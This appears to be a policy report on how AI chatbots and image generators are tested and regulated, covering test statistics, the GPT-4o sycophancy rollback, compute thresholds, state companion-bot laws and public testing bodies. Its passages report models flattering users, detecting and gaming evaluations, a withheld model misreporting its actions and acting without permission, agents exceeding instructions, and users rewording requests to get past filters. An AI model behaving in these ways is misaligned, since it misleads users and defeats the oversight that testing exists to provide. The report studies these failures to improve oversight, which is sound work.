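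A chatbot can recognize a risk without acting on it. Nine of the chatbots in the SAFE-Teen test saved the reasoning they produced before replying. When that reasoning missed the risk, 66% of the replies failed. When it mentioned the risk but didn't plan everything the criteria required, 58% failed, and when it planned every required step, 14% failed. A developer who knew this would work on how the chatbot responds to a danger as well as on whether it notices one.

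### What 3,000 safe answers prove

Suppose a company sends a chatbot 3,000 requests and finds no failures. The true failure rate may still be above zero, because the company may have been lucky. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of getting 3,000 safe answers in a row is (1 − *p*)^3000, which is about 5% when *p* is 0.1%. A higher rate would make that result even less likely, so the company can say with 95% confidence that the rate is no more than about 0.1%. Statisticians estimate this limit by dividing 3 by the number of requests, a shortcut called the rule of three that applies when a test finds no failures.

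At 10 million requests a day, a failure rate of 0.1% could mean up to 10,000 failures a day. To lower that upper limit to 10, the company would need to test 3 million requests without a failure. A person grading one answer a minute would take 50,000 hours to check them, so researchers use AI graders even though they make mistakes.

The rule applies to filters too. Zhu and colleagues' filter raised no false alarms on 200 harmless pictures, but its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 1.5%. At that rate, it would wrongly block 150,000 of every 10 million harmless pictures. A perfect score in a category with 40 tests, as in *SafeGen-Bench*, is consistent with a failure rate of up to about 7%.

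### Why users don't behave like test requests

The calculation assumes that the test requests are a random sample of what users will ask, which is almost never true. Testers choose dangerous requests, while most users want help with an email or a picture for a birthday card. If only one in 1,000 of the 10 million daily requests resembled those in the test, the same result would be consistent with 10 failures a day of the kind the company tested for, rather than 10,000.

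Tests can also underestimate a risk, because people who want a forbidden output don't give up after one refusal. If a safeguard fails 0.1% of the time and each attempt is independent, a user who tries 1,000 different wordings has a 63% chance of getting through at least once. That user can then publish the wording that worked, as Grok's users did in their guides to its filters. After that, the safeguard may fail nearly every time for that request, even though the model hasn't changed since the test.

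Users in distress may hint at a problem, joke about it or use local slang. *EMPATH* (2026) is a benchmark for emotional-support chatbots in Mexican Spanish, whose speakers express distress differently from English speakers and need different crisis services. A chatbot could do well on an English test and still refer a teenager in Mexico to an American helpline.

Models also increasingly detect tests and can behave better during them than in ordinary use, as Mills (2026) reports in *AI Evaluations Go Mandatory as Models Game Tests*.

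A company can reduce some of these problems by using real conversations. *Beyond Simulations* (2026) ran four published sets of test questions and examined 20,000 real conversations with a mental-health chatbot. The maker of a new product has to take such conversations from a similar product or a small trial.

### The ChatGPT update that flattered its users

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The updated model flattered users excessively, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

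OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes several ways the company had tested the update. Automated tests of the model's behaviour and of skills such as maths and coding generally gave good results. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered direct harm by malicious users, though OpenAI also checked answers about subjects such as suicide. A small number of real users tried the update and seemed to like it. None of the tests used to decide on the launch measured flattery, although OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk for some time.

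Some of the experts who tried the model by hand said that it "felt" slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway because its automated tests and user trial had gone well. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) thought the company's biggest mistake was trusting those results over the experts' impressions.

That criticism is fair, but it is hard to justify delaying a release because of a vague feeling about a model's tone, and testers may have similar feelings about many updates that turn out to be fine. The more basic mistake was leaving flattery off the list of harms, which is the first step of the procedure. Because nobody was grading the answers for flattery, OpenAI could have run 3 million more requests without finding the fault.

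The user trial was misleading for this purpose, because people often like being flattered. OpenAI had also used ratings from users to train the update, and thinks this probably made the model more agreeable. It was therefore checking the model partly with the same kind of feedback that had probably helped cause the problem.

This case supports the argument for acting after release. OpenAI noticed the problem within about three days of real use, and an outside tester checking for the same list of harms would have missed it too. But the company could undo the update only because it hadn't published the model's weights.

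When testers miss a harm, they can test for it in later releases. OpenAI added tests for flattery and promised to treat personality faults as a reason to block a launch, even when it could not measure them precisely. If companies had to report such faults, each could also test for the ones that others had found.

### Harm that builds up over time

Many safety tests use single messages or short conversations. *The Slow Drift of Support* (2026) describes a danger these tests can miss, in which a chatbot comforts a distressed person so often that the person comes to depend on it. None of the chatbot's replies is obviously wrong, and a grader who saw only one might give it full marks.

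Mock and colleagues measured part of this effect. Without the instruction about teenagers, failures on mental-health diagnosis rose by 11.8 percentage points when the simulated teenager pushed back against a refusal. Failures on emotional dependence rose by 17.6 points when the teenager declined help from other people. A test that stopped at the chatbot's first refusal or first offer of help would have missed these additional failures.

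But 20 exchanges are still very few. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* also used 20, after trials of 10 to 30 exchanges showed that most conversations had stabilized by about the 15th. That may be enough to see how a chatbot handles one crisis. But a teenager who sends 40 messages a night for three months sends 3,600, or 180 times as many as in the test, and the chatbot may remember some of what was said in earlier weeks.

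A developer could simulate three months of conversation in much less time, with the memory feature switched on, to see whether the chatbot's replies deteriorate. But the simulation wouldn't show whether the conversations harm a real teenager, such as by causing them to lose sleep or lose touch with friends. The simulated messages may also be unrealistic. Clinicians rated a sample of those in the SAFE-Teen test as mostly or very realistic, but Mock and colleagues didn't ask any teenagers.

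Trials with real people provide better evidence, and companies can run them before release. OpenAI and MIT's trial took 28 days. A trial that long is too slow for monthly updates but reasonable for a major new feature, such as memory of past conversations, if the participants are adults and someone is watching for signs of harm.

### When the model passes and the product fails

Mock and colleagues tested chatbots through the service that developers use rather than the apps that teenagers use. The tests in *Beyond Simulations* also left out the protections that companies build around a model. Such results can make a product look more dangerous than it is.

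Tests before release can make a system look safer than it is. Suppose a tester asks an image model for nude pictures of named people, and the model refuses every time. The company then puts the model behind a button under every photograph on a social network, as X did with Grok. The test couldn't have shown who could edit whose photographs, or where the results would appear, because that depends on the product rather than the model.

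*EMPATH* argues for testing the system as people will use it, including the software around the model. For an image editor, a tester could open two accounts, post a volunteer's photograph from one, and check what the other account can do to it and who can see the result. This would take minutes, but it requires access to the unfinished product, which a law giving testers access only to models would not provide.

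### When the law forbids the test

The ability to make sexual images of children is the most serious fault in an image generator and the hardest to test for legally. Making or possessing such images is a crime in Britain even if a computer generated them, so a tester who proved that a model could make them might commit the crime in the process. According to the UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (2025), this prevented developers from carrying out the tests, and the authorities could act only after somebody had made and shared the images. The Internet Watch Foundation, a charity, said in *AI imagery getting more ‘extreme’ as IWF welcomes new rules* (2025) that even images produced by accident during a test could break the law.

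In November 2025 the government proposed a legal defence for authorised testers, such as AI developers and the foundation itself. These testers would also be able to check for extreme pornography and non-consensual intimate images. The defence became part of the Crime and Policing Act, which received royal assent on 29 April 2026, according to DWF's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026).

The UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025) explains that a minister must authorise testers under the Act through regulations, which both Houses of Parliament must first approve. The defence permits testing but doesn't require it, so a developer still has no duty to find out what its model can do. The BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing* reported that some campaigners wanted the government to go further.

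The defence matters more because the same Act, the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), creates a new offence of making, possessing or supplying a program made or adapted to create child abuse images. The maximum sentence is five years in prison. The offence was not yet in force in August 2026. Once it is, a researcher will need a defence to possess one of these programs for study.

Testers without authorisation can look for indirect evidence. If a model readily produces both nude adults and clothed children, it can probably combine the two, and its developer could remove one or the other from the training data. But only a direct test can show whether a filter designed to catch the combination works, and very few organisations should be allowed to run one.

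### Tests that catch obvious faults cheaply

These weaknesses matter little when a fault is common and easy to describe. If an image editor undresses a stranger on request half the time, ten attempts have a 99.9% chance of exposing the fault. If it does so one time in ten, 30 attempts have a 96% chance. In the 2025 comparison of chatbots facing teenage health emergencies, the companion chatbots responded appropriately in only 22% of conversations. At that rate, three test conversations would have had about a 99% chance of producing at least one inappropriate response.

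Such a fault can also be quick to fix. The instruction Mock and colleagues gave the chatbots reduced the failure rate for all 18, and a company could add something similar in an afternoon. Such an instruction wouldn't make the chatbot safe, but releasing a product for teenagers without trying one is hard to defend.

Tests sometimes change what companies release. Britain's AI Security Institute has found problems that developers fixed before deployment, and in September 2026 OpenAI held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of its own tests. Zeff (2026) reports in the Wall Street Journal article *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* that the model was due out in October but was worse than its predecessor in two ways. It was not always honest with users about what it had done, and it went ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools and services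 when that might be unsafe.

OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said that the delayed model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026). Comparing a new model with an earlier one is a useful way to set a limit. If the new model must not deceive people more than the old one did, nobody has to decide how much deception is acceptable in the abstract. But the old model may already have deceived people too much.

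The decision shows that tests can stop a release even when a company has a strong commercial reason to go ahead. It is weaker evidence that regulators can leave such decisions to companies alone. NPR reports that OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models a week earlier, after disclosing that some of its agents had exceeded their instructions, and that AI executives were due to meet President Trump the day after the announcement. A company under less scrutiny might have released the model. OpenAI was also already looking for these faults, whereas in April 2025 it had not been testing for flattery.

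### The lack of an agreed standard

Lawmakers who require testing have to define what counts as an adequate test or let somebody else define it. Mills reports that no settled standards exist. The EU requires makers of the most capable models to evaluate them, and Australia is considering a law that would require independent evaluations, but neither has specified which methods would be adequate.

The existing international standards are mostly about management. ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, sets out how an organisation should manage AI risks. NIST, the US standards agency, published voluntary guidance on generative AI in July 2024. Neither specifies a set of test requests and a maximum failure rate for chatbots or image generators. China's official question banks have pass marks, but they were designed partly to enforce censorship.

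A limit on failure rates means little without a standard test. A rule that a chatbot must fail no more than 20% of the time could be easy or impossible to meet, depending on who wrote the questions, whether the test included the standing instruction, and whether failing one version of a scenario counted as failing the whole scenario. A company that made all these choices itself could probably pass without changing its product.

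Publishing one official set of questions would solve that problem, but developers could then train their models on it. A better standard would set the method and keep the questions secret. It could specify the minimum number of requests for each harm, how closely an AI grader must agree with human experts, and whether testers have to use the finished product. The evaluator would write new questions for each test. Results from different years would be harder to compare, but a good score would be better evidence of how the system behaves with questions its developer hasn't seen.

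## Which systems the rules should cover, and how expected capability decides it

Even a good test helps only with the systems that are required to take it. Lawmakers can choose those systems by how capable the underlying model is or by what the finished product is for, and the choice depends partly on how fast they expect models to improve. People who expect models to become good at nearly all intellectual work within a few years think a list of risky uses written today will leave out most of the dangerous ones, so they would rather check every model above some level of ability. People who expect slower change think there is time to see which products cause trouble, and that rules for those products would cost much less than checking every capable model.

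### How far expectations differ

In surveys Anthropic published in October 2026 as *The AI expectations gap*, 91% of staff respondents expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of American adults. The two groups largely agreed on what AI could already do, so they disagreed mainly about how fast it would improve.

Anthropic's official forecast predicted even faster progress. In March 2025, the company told the White House that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027, meaning systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* quotes this prediction and explains why its author doubted the forecast.

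In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, asked a panel about a harder milestone, AI that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming it happens this century, the median forecast was 2050 among experts and 2047 among "superforecasters", people with excellent records of predictions.

These answers differ less than they seem to, because AI could make one great discovery decades before it outperforms good professionals at every desk job. But even a five-year gap matters to legislators, since the EU's AI Act took more than three years to become law after it was proposed.

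Recent measurements give some support to people who expect fast gains. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on the research group's index of AI capabilities has grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. But the index measures models, and *AI as Normal Technology* argues that products spread through society much more slowly than models improve.

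The forecast matters most for weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, where the worst dangers may come from models that don't exist yet. It matters much less for fake nudes and companion chatbots, which already exist. Regulators can decide whether to write rules for them without predicting what AI will be able to do in 2047.

### How the AI Act came to cover models

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, a year and a half before ChatGPT was released, and based the rules on how AI systems are used. The proposal would have banned a few uses, such as social scoring by governments, and put strict duties on "high-risk" ones, such as screening job applicants. Chatbots would mostly have had to make clear that they were machines.

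ChatGPT, released in November 2022, fitted this plan badly because it wasn't built for one particular use. The same model could suggest a recipe and rank job applicants. Under rules based only on use, a company that ranked applicants with it would have been responsible for a model it hadn't built and couldn't inspect.

EU governments put general-purpose AI into their negotiating position in December 2022, and Parliament added duties for "foundation models" in June 2023. That November, France, Germany and Italy argued that the law should instead regulate applications and leave models to codes of conduct. The December compromise kept the rules on uses and added two levels of duties for models, the stricter one for models that pose systemic risk.

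The ban on undressing tools, added in 2026, depends on what a system produces. The wording that Jarovsky reproduces has no compute threshold, so it covers models of any size. The Act now selects systems in three ways. The oldest, used in the high-risk rules, will take effect last because legislators have postponed those rules, while the duties for models already apply.

### What counts as a general-purpose model

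The Act defines a general-purpose model as one that can competently perform a wide range of tasks, which is too vague for a company to check. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) therefore give a simpler test. A model normally qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 arithmetic operations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. If training took more than 10^25 operations, the Act presumes that the model also poses systemic risk.

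For many language models, a developer can estimate the number of operations with one formula:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the fragments of words it learns from. The factor of 6 comes from the operations each parameter takes part in for each token, about two when the model processes the token and about four more when the training program works out how to adjust the parameter. A model with one billion parameters therefore reaches 10^23 operations after about 17 trillion tokens (10^23 ÷ (6 × 10^9) ≈ 1.7 × 10^13).

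| Parameters | Training tokens | Operations | Where the model falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.8 billion | 3.3 trillion | 7.5 × 10^22 | below the EU's first line |
| 1 billion | 17 trillion | 10^23 | at the EU's first line |
| 600 million | 36 trillion | 1.3 × 10^23 | above the EU's first line |
| 100 billion | 17 trillion | 10^25 | at the EU's line for systemic risk |
| 1 trillion | 17 trillion | 10^26 | at the line in California's SB 53 |

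The models in the first and third rows are real, though the Commission doesn't name them. The larger of the two falls below the threshold because its developer trained it on much less text.

The Commission's draft had set the first threshold at 10^22, as Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) notes. The Commission raised it after deciding that the smallest models it had used as examples came from academics and other non-commercial researchers, whom it didn't want to regulate.

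The test is only a guide. A model above the line is outside the rules if it can do only a narrow set of tasks. The Commission's examples include models that transcribe speech, generate music, sharpen images, or fill in damaged or missing parts of pictures. Excluding that last kind makes sense for a photo-restoration tool, but many undressing tools work in the same way, by blanking out the clothes and generating a body in the gap. A model with a narrow purpose probably won't help anyone build a weapon, but it can still cause other kinds of harm.

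Most 3D generators fall outside the test, however much computing power their developers use, because the list of outputs doesn't include meshes or other 3D shapes. One could still qualify if it were exceptionally versatile. Interactive world models such as Genie 3 are harder to classify, because they turn a written description into moving pictures and so might count as text-to-video. There is little evidence of harm from 3D tools, so leaving most of them out is reasonable for now.

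### Do the tools behind fake nudes reach the stricter line?

One of the Commission's examples is an image generator with one billion parameters. The formula above doesn't suit image generators, so the Commission estimated the number of operations from the hardware instead. The developer used 200,000 hours on chips that could each perform 300 trillion operations a second, and the Commission assumed they ran at half that speed. This comes to about 1.1 × 10^23 operations. The Commission accepts estimates with a 30% margin of error, so a model this close to the first line could fall on either side of it.

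It is far below the stricter threshold of 10^25 operations, which would take about 18.5 million hours on the same chips, or five months on 5,000 of them. Specialist undressing tools are often adapted from open-weight image models of roughly this kind, and adapting one takes very little extra computing, so these tools probably fall short of the stricter threshold by a factor of around 100.

Large video generators are much closer to the threshold. Meta said in 2024 that it had trained its Movie Gen video model on up to 6,144 Nvidia H100 chips. At the speed the Commission assumes for those chips, 6,144 of them would perform 10^25 operations in about 38 days. Google and OpenAI didn't disclose how much computing power they used to train Veo 3 or Sora 2 when they released them, so outsiders can't say with confidence whether the leading video models exceed the threshold.

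Grok is the awkward case, because in January 2026 it was producing far more undressed images than the specialist sites. xAI signed the part of the EU's Code of Practice meant for models with systemic risk, which suggests that it expected its main model to be in the stricter tier. But if so, Grok's chatbot is in that tier because of the computing power used to train it, and the image editor would have been just as harmful with a model a hundredth of the size.

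### Compute as a measure of capability

Legislators like compute because a company can estimate it before training starts. Under the AI Act, a company has to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold for stricter rules, which can be months before there is anything to test. When the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explained the threshold, only a handful of companies were developing models with systemic risk, so it also exempted nearly all other developers from the stricter rules.

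Training compute is useful for deciding which systems to cover only if it tracks what models can do. In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year had taken fewer than 10^26 operations to train. These included some that set new performance records, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). California's SB 53 and Hawley and Blumenthal's Senate bill both set their thresholds at 10^26. A rule that applied that threshold model by model would therefore have missed most of Anthropic's releases that year.

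On the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) pointed out in *backslashN's Shortform* that the total includes the later stages of training and that many of the models used considerably less than 10^26. Another user replied that the statement covered only "most" models, so the very largest may still have crossed the threshold. In that case, SB 53 would still apply to Anthropic as a company, even if many of its models didn't count. The EU's threshold is ten times lower and probably covers more of them.

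One reason for the mismatch is that training keeps getting more efficient. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put models tested on different benchmarks onto a single scale and estimated that efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, an ability that takes 10^26 operations to train this year would take about 1.7 × 10^25 next year and 2.8 × 10^24 the year after, which is also below the EU's stricter threshold.

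Another is reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and the training program rewards good results. Radar Digital reports that three successive Claude Sonnet models predicted text almost equally well after the first stage of training, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 predicted text better than OpenAI's o3 but scored lower, at 137 compared with 149.

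OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed using prediction scores to set shared limits for the most advanced models. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) welcomed the idea but thought the measure had drawbacks as a basis for limits. For example, developers could stay under the limit while relying more on reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment risks. Anthropic would rather combine tests of the finished model with measures of how well it can evade monitoring and how much AI contributes to building the next model. It would also give independent evaluators access to check.

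The Commission's counting rules leave another gap. In distillation, a developer trains a small model to imitate a large one, and the operations used to train the large one don't count towards the small one's total. A company could distil another firm's model of 5 × 10^25 operations into one of 2 × 10^24 that could do many of the same tasks, and the small model would fall below the threshold for the stricter rules.

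A fixed compute threshold also catches more models as companies spend more on training. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that between 103 and 306 models would exceed 10^25 operations by the end of 2028. Epoch AI similarly concluded that regulators will have to cope with many models or keep raising the threshold. But raising it makes the efficiency problem worse. A threshold of 10^26 leaves officials with fewer models to check but misses most of this year's Claude models.

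Compute thresholds are most defensible when regulators use them to start an inquiry, not to settle it. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends updating them and using other measures alongside them, and the AI Act allows for both. The Commission can change the threshold without a new law. It can also designate a smaller model as posing systemic risk if it is as capable as the most advanced models, and a company can argue that its large model is less capable than those. Safeguards don't support that argument, because they reduce the danger without changing what the model is capable of. This arrangement is sensible, but it works only if officials look for capable small models, because companies don't have to report training compute that is below the threshold.

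### Twelve states that define the product instead

American states have mostly taken the other route. Twelve had passed laws on companion chatbots by September 2026, according to *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). The laws in New York, California and Hawaii are in force, and the other nine take effect in 2027. None of the definitions that Tobey and colleagues describe depends on how much computing power was used to train the model.

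Most of the laws cover chatbots that have human-like features and sustain a relationship over several conversations. Those in Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska are broader and cover any chatbot that "simulates human conversation and interaction". All of the laws except Hawaii's exempt business tools or narrow functions, such as a limited feature in a video game.

The narrow definition covers an app that offers teenagers an imaginary boyfriend but not a bank's help assistant. The broad one would cover both, but its exception for business tools excludes the bank's assistant. ChatGPT is harder to classify because people use it for spreadsheets and also confide in it. IAPP's *As chatbots go mainstream, new laws proliferate* notes that the definitions are often broad enough to include all-purpose services like this. Before California's 2025 law took effect, Crowell & Moring's *New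 Calif. Chatbot Bill May Make AI Assistants Into Liabilities* warned that it might also cover chatbots on ordinary company websites.

There is a good case for including general assistants. They did much better than companion chatbots in the comparison of simulated teenage emergencies, but Adam Raine and Amaurie Lacey were using ChatGPT when they died. A definition limited to products sold as companions would have missed both cases.

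Companies can also redesign a product to fall outside a law's definition. If a law covers only chatbots that sustain a relationship, a company might turn off its chatbot's memory of past conversations. This shouldn't worry legislators much, because critics blame memory, among other features, for users' dependence. An exemption based on who owns the chatbot or where it appears gives companies no such reason to make it safer.

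### Lobbying over the exemptions

In March 2026 Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* compared bills in Colorado, Hawaii, Arizona, Georgia, Nebraska and Idaho. All six closely resembled a law that Oregon had just passed, but five exempted chatbots built into another service, which could have excluded popular chatbots from Meta and Google. Some of the bills allowed only the state's attorney general to enforce them, so families couldn't sue.

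Google publicly supported the bills in Hawaii, Nebraska and Arizona, and its representative suggested changes to the text at a hearing in Hawaii. The Chamber of Progress, a trade group whose members include Google and OpenAI, said it hadn't seen a model bill and that Google's requests had been consistent. Neither Google nor the sponsors answered Transformer's questions about who wrote the exemptions. Six months later, McQue (2026), in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws — while pushing for loopholes*, reported for NPR that technology companies were still trying to shape the rules to exempt some of their main products.

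The exemption for chatbots inside other services is hard to justify on safety grounds. Grok's image editor was so damaging because it was inside a social network. A chatbot inside a messaging app that teenagers already use could reach far more of them than a separate companion app.

The lobbying hasn't succeeded everywhere. Tobey and colleagues describe Hawaii's law as having none of the usual exceptions, although the bill Google supported there had one in March. Arizona isn't among the twelve states. In California, the narrower of two bills became law. Industry groups backed it in 2025, while child-safety advocates mostly backed the other, Hendrix and Lima-Strong (2025) reported in *California Becomes Frontline in Battle Over AI Companions*.

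Forecasts about AI explain only part of why states chose product rules. Miller (2025) reported in MLex that legislators were giving up broad bills on "high-risk" AI after resistance from industry and the Trump administration, and would focus on companion chatbots. President Trump had asked Congress to override many state AI laws but to spare those that protect children, according to MultiState's *AI Chatbot Regulation for Minors Gains Bipartisan Momentum in 2026*. A legislator who expected superintelligence by 2030 might still have sponsored a chatbot bill because it was the AI bill most likely to survive.

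Chatbot legislation has also broadened. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The Chatbot Moment* found that the first chatbot laws focused on telling users they were talking to a machine and referring people in crisis to help. Bills in 2026 often added rules on data protection, professional licensing and designs that keep people talking. A definition written for one modest duty can therefore determine who must meet several heavier ones.

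### Where British law leaves gaps

Britain has no general definition of either kind. The Product Regulation and Metrology Act 2025, which gives ministers power to update product-safety rules, defines a product as a tangible item. A teddy bear with a chatbot inside it is therefore a product, but the same chatbot in a phone app isn't, even if the same child uses the app for longer.

Parliament wrote the Online Safety Act 2023 for social networks, search engines and pornography sites, so Ofcom could investigate X, but not xAI, over Grok. As passed, the Act largely did not cover chatbots that talk privately to one person without searching the web or producing pornography.

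Extending the Act to every chatbot would close only part of this gap. Its duties concern illegal content and, for children, certain kinds of harmful content, such as material that encourages suicide. A regulator could use them against a chatbot that gave a child instructions for self-harm, but they would be little use if a lonely child stopped seeing her friends after months of comforting nightly conversations with a chatbot, because no single message would be illegal or obviously harmful.

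The new offence in the Crime and Policing Act 2026 works differently, because it covers a program made or adapted to create child abuse images, whether or not anyone has used it. Parliament can therefore write a rule about a generator and not just about its output. But the offence applies to only one kind of tool, and a developer whose general image model can also make such images may not have "made or adapted" it for that purpose.

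### Modified models and open weights

Rules about models also have to cover modified models, which the Commission treats differently depending on who makes the change. If the original developer keeps training a model, the Commission treats the result as the same model, and the developer must keep its assessment up to date. If another company modifies the model, that company normally takes on a developer's duties only when the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original.

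Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains that those duties then cover only the changes, and that the original developer may still have duties of its own. The threshold is very high. When the rule was in draft, the AI Office knew of no modification big enough to bring anyone into the stricter tier, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. The Commission says the rule is mainly for the future.

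For the one-billion-parameter image generator, the threshold of a third of the original computing power is about 67,000 hours on the same chips. Someone who spent 100 hours retraining it on pornography to produce realistic nudes would use 1/670 of that, even though this change would matter most to potential victims. The computing power used for a modification is therefore a poor guide to how dangerous it is.

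A rule about products can cover changes to a product, as Adam's Law and the Digital Services Act do. X's decision to put image editing under every picture needed little or no new training, so a compute threshold would not have covered it. The weakness of product rules is that the company is the first to judge whether a change is big enough to count.

The EU regulates open-weight models more lightly. Their developers don't have to prepare technical documents for officials or for businesses that build on the model if the licence is genuinely free, the weights are public and the developer makes no money from access. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. The exemption doesn't apply if the model poses systemic risk.

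The Commission justifies lighter duties for open models on the grounds that they are already transparent and help other people innovate, which is true of most of them. But as a result, the image models people most often adapt for abuse have some of the lightest duties in the Act. The ban on undressing tools partly makes up for this. It applies to AI systems, so it clearly covers anyone who turns an open model into an undressing app. It is less clear whether the ban covers a developer who publishes only the weights, because the Act generally treats a model as one component of a system.

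### What each mistake costs

A rule that covers too many systems delays harmless products and makes them more expensive. It also gives officials more files than they can read, so they may miss a dangerous system. Small companies suffer most, and if enough of them complain, legislators may add exemptions that the best-connected companies help to write.

When a rule covers too few systems, nobody has a duty to look for harm from the systems it leaves out, and that harm can go on for a long time before anyone with power notices. Users may also move to the exempt products. If a state regulates companion apps but not chatbots inside social networks, some lonely teenagers will use those chatbots instead.

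Which mistake is worse depends heavily on what the rule requires. Suppose a country has 1,000 chatbots, 20 of them would each cause £2 million of harm, and any kind of check prevents half of that harm. Checking all 1,000 would prevent £20 million of harm. That is worthwhile if the check is a £5,000 self-assessment, which would cost £5 million in total, but not if it is a £100,000 outside test, which would cost £100 million. With a narrower definition that covered only 50 chatbots, including 15 of the dangerous ones, the outside test would prevent £15 million of harm for £5 million.

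A legislature can define the covered systems broadly if the duty is light, but needs a narrow definition if the duty is burdensome. Many arguments about definitions are really about how burdensome the duty is. The trade bodies that fought over the word "companion" in California would have cared much less if the law had only required a notice saying that the chatbot isn't human.

The trade-off is different for the most powerful models, because one missed model could matter more than all the others together. Someone who puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in 100 will accept far more unnecessary testing to avoid missing it than someone who puts it at one in a million. No survey can settle which of them is right, but a legislature can limit the harm from being wrong. It can start with a low threshold and light duties, as the EU did for general-purpose models, and let officials raise either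 one without waiting three years for another law.

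## Who could do the testing, and what it would cost

Britain, the United States and the European Union already have public bodies that can do some of the testing, and private evaluators are offering to do more. But the public bodies are small and look mainly for threats to national security, and the private evaluators usually work for the companies whose products they examine.

### Britain's AI Security Institute

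Britain's AI Security Institute is the best established public tester. By its own account, it has more than 100 technical staff, £66 million a year and priority use of publicly funded supercomputers. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) promised another £120 million in October, a large increase even if the institute spends it over several years.

The institute depends on developers' consent, and DSIT (2026), the government department that runs it, reports access agreements with all the major ones. But in September 2026 the White House asked American companies to withhold new models from the institute until US agencies had finished their own reviews, according to *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026). Access returned after 17 days. The episode gives some support to Jonathan Reynolds's fear that Britain could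 lose access to foreign models. It also weakens his case for relying on goodwill, because Britain lost access even though it hadn't passed a testing law.

Neither the institute nor its American and European counterparts seem to publish a standard length for a test. Testers often have only until the company's launch date. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had given staff and outside testers only days to examine some new models, compared with six months for GPT-4. In a few days, testers can run the questions they already have but have little time to follow up a strange answer.

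### The American centre and the hacking tests

The American equivalent began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. It is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, because the Trump administration calls AI in general "Super Intelligence". It too depends on voluntary agreements. In May 2026, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The centre had completed more than 40 evaluations by then.

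Developers often give the centre models with their safeguards reduced or removed. This is a sensible way to test whether a model could help someone build a weapon, but a poor way to test an image editor. Almost any good image model can produce a nude, so the public's protection depends on the filter.

The centre is also short of money. IFP, a Washington think tank, puts the centre's budget at about $15 million a year. It estimates that a minimal version of the centre would need $26 million, and one able to do everything in the administration's AI plan would need $84 million. The president requested $27 million for the 2027 fiscal year.

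Its independence is also in doubt. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), the centre has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) adds that the centre's officials were asked to report informally to a White House office. The public can't put much trust in a tester that doesn't publish its research and answers to politicians, even though a government may have good reasons to keep some weapons research secret.

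The United States also has a voluntary scheme for testing whether new models can carry out cyberattacks. President Trump ordered it on 2 June 2026 and the White House finished it in August, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*. CBS News reported in September, in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, that the White House still hadn't published it, so outsiders couldn't tell what result would count as alarming.

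### Auditors under the White House accord

Leading AI companies have also promised to hire private auditors. On 29 September 2026, they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with President Trump. According to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire the auditors by 31 December.

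Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, on 31 January 2027. The companies will therefore hire their auditors before anyone knows what standard the auditors should apply. SpaceX's participation matters for image abuse because SpaceX owns xAI, which develops Grok. But an audit of internal controls might check only whether xAI followed its own procedures, without testing what Grok does with an uploaded photograph.

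### The EU's AI Office

The AI Office has by far the strongest legal powers, since it can demand access to a model and evaluate it without the company's consent, but it has fewer people to use them. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) cites a New York Times finding that the office's safety unit has only about 40 people. The office can hire outside experts, and in 2025 the Commission advertised contracts worth about €9 million for help with evaluations on subjects including weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and manipulation.

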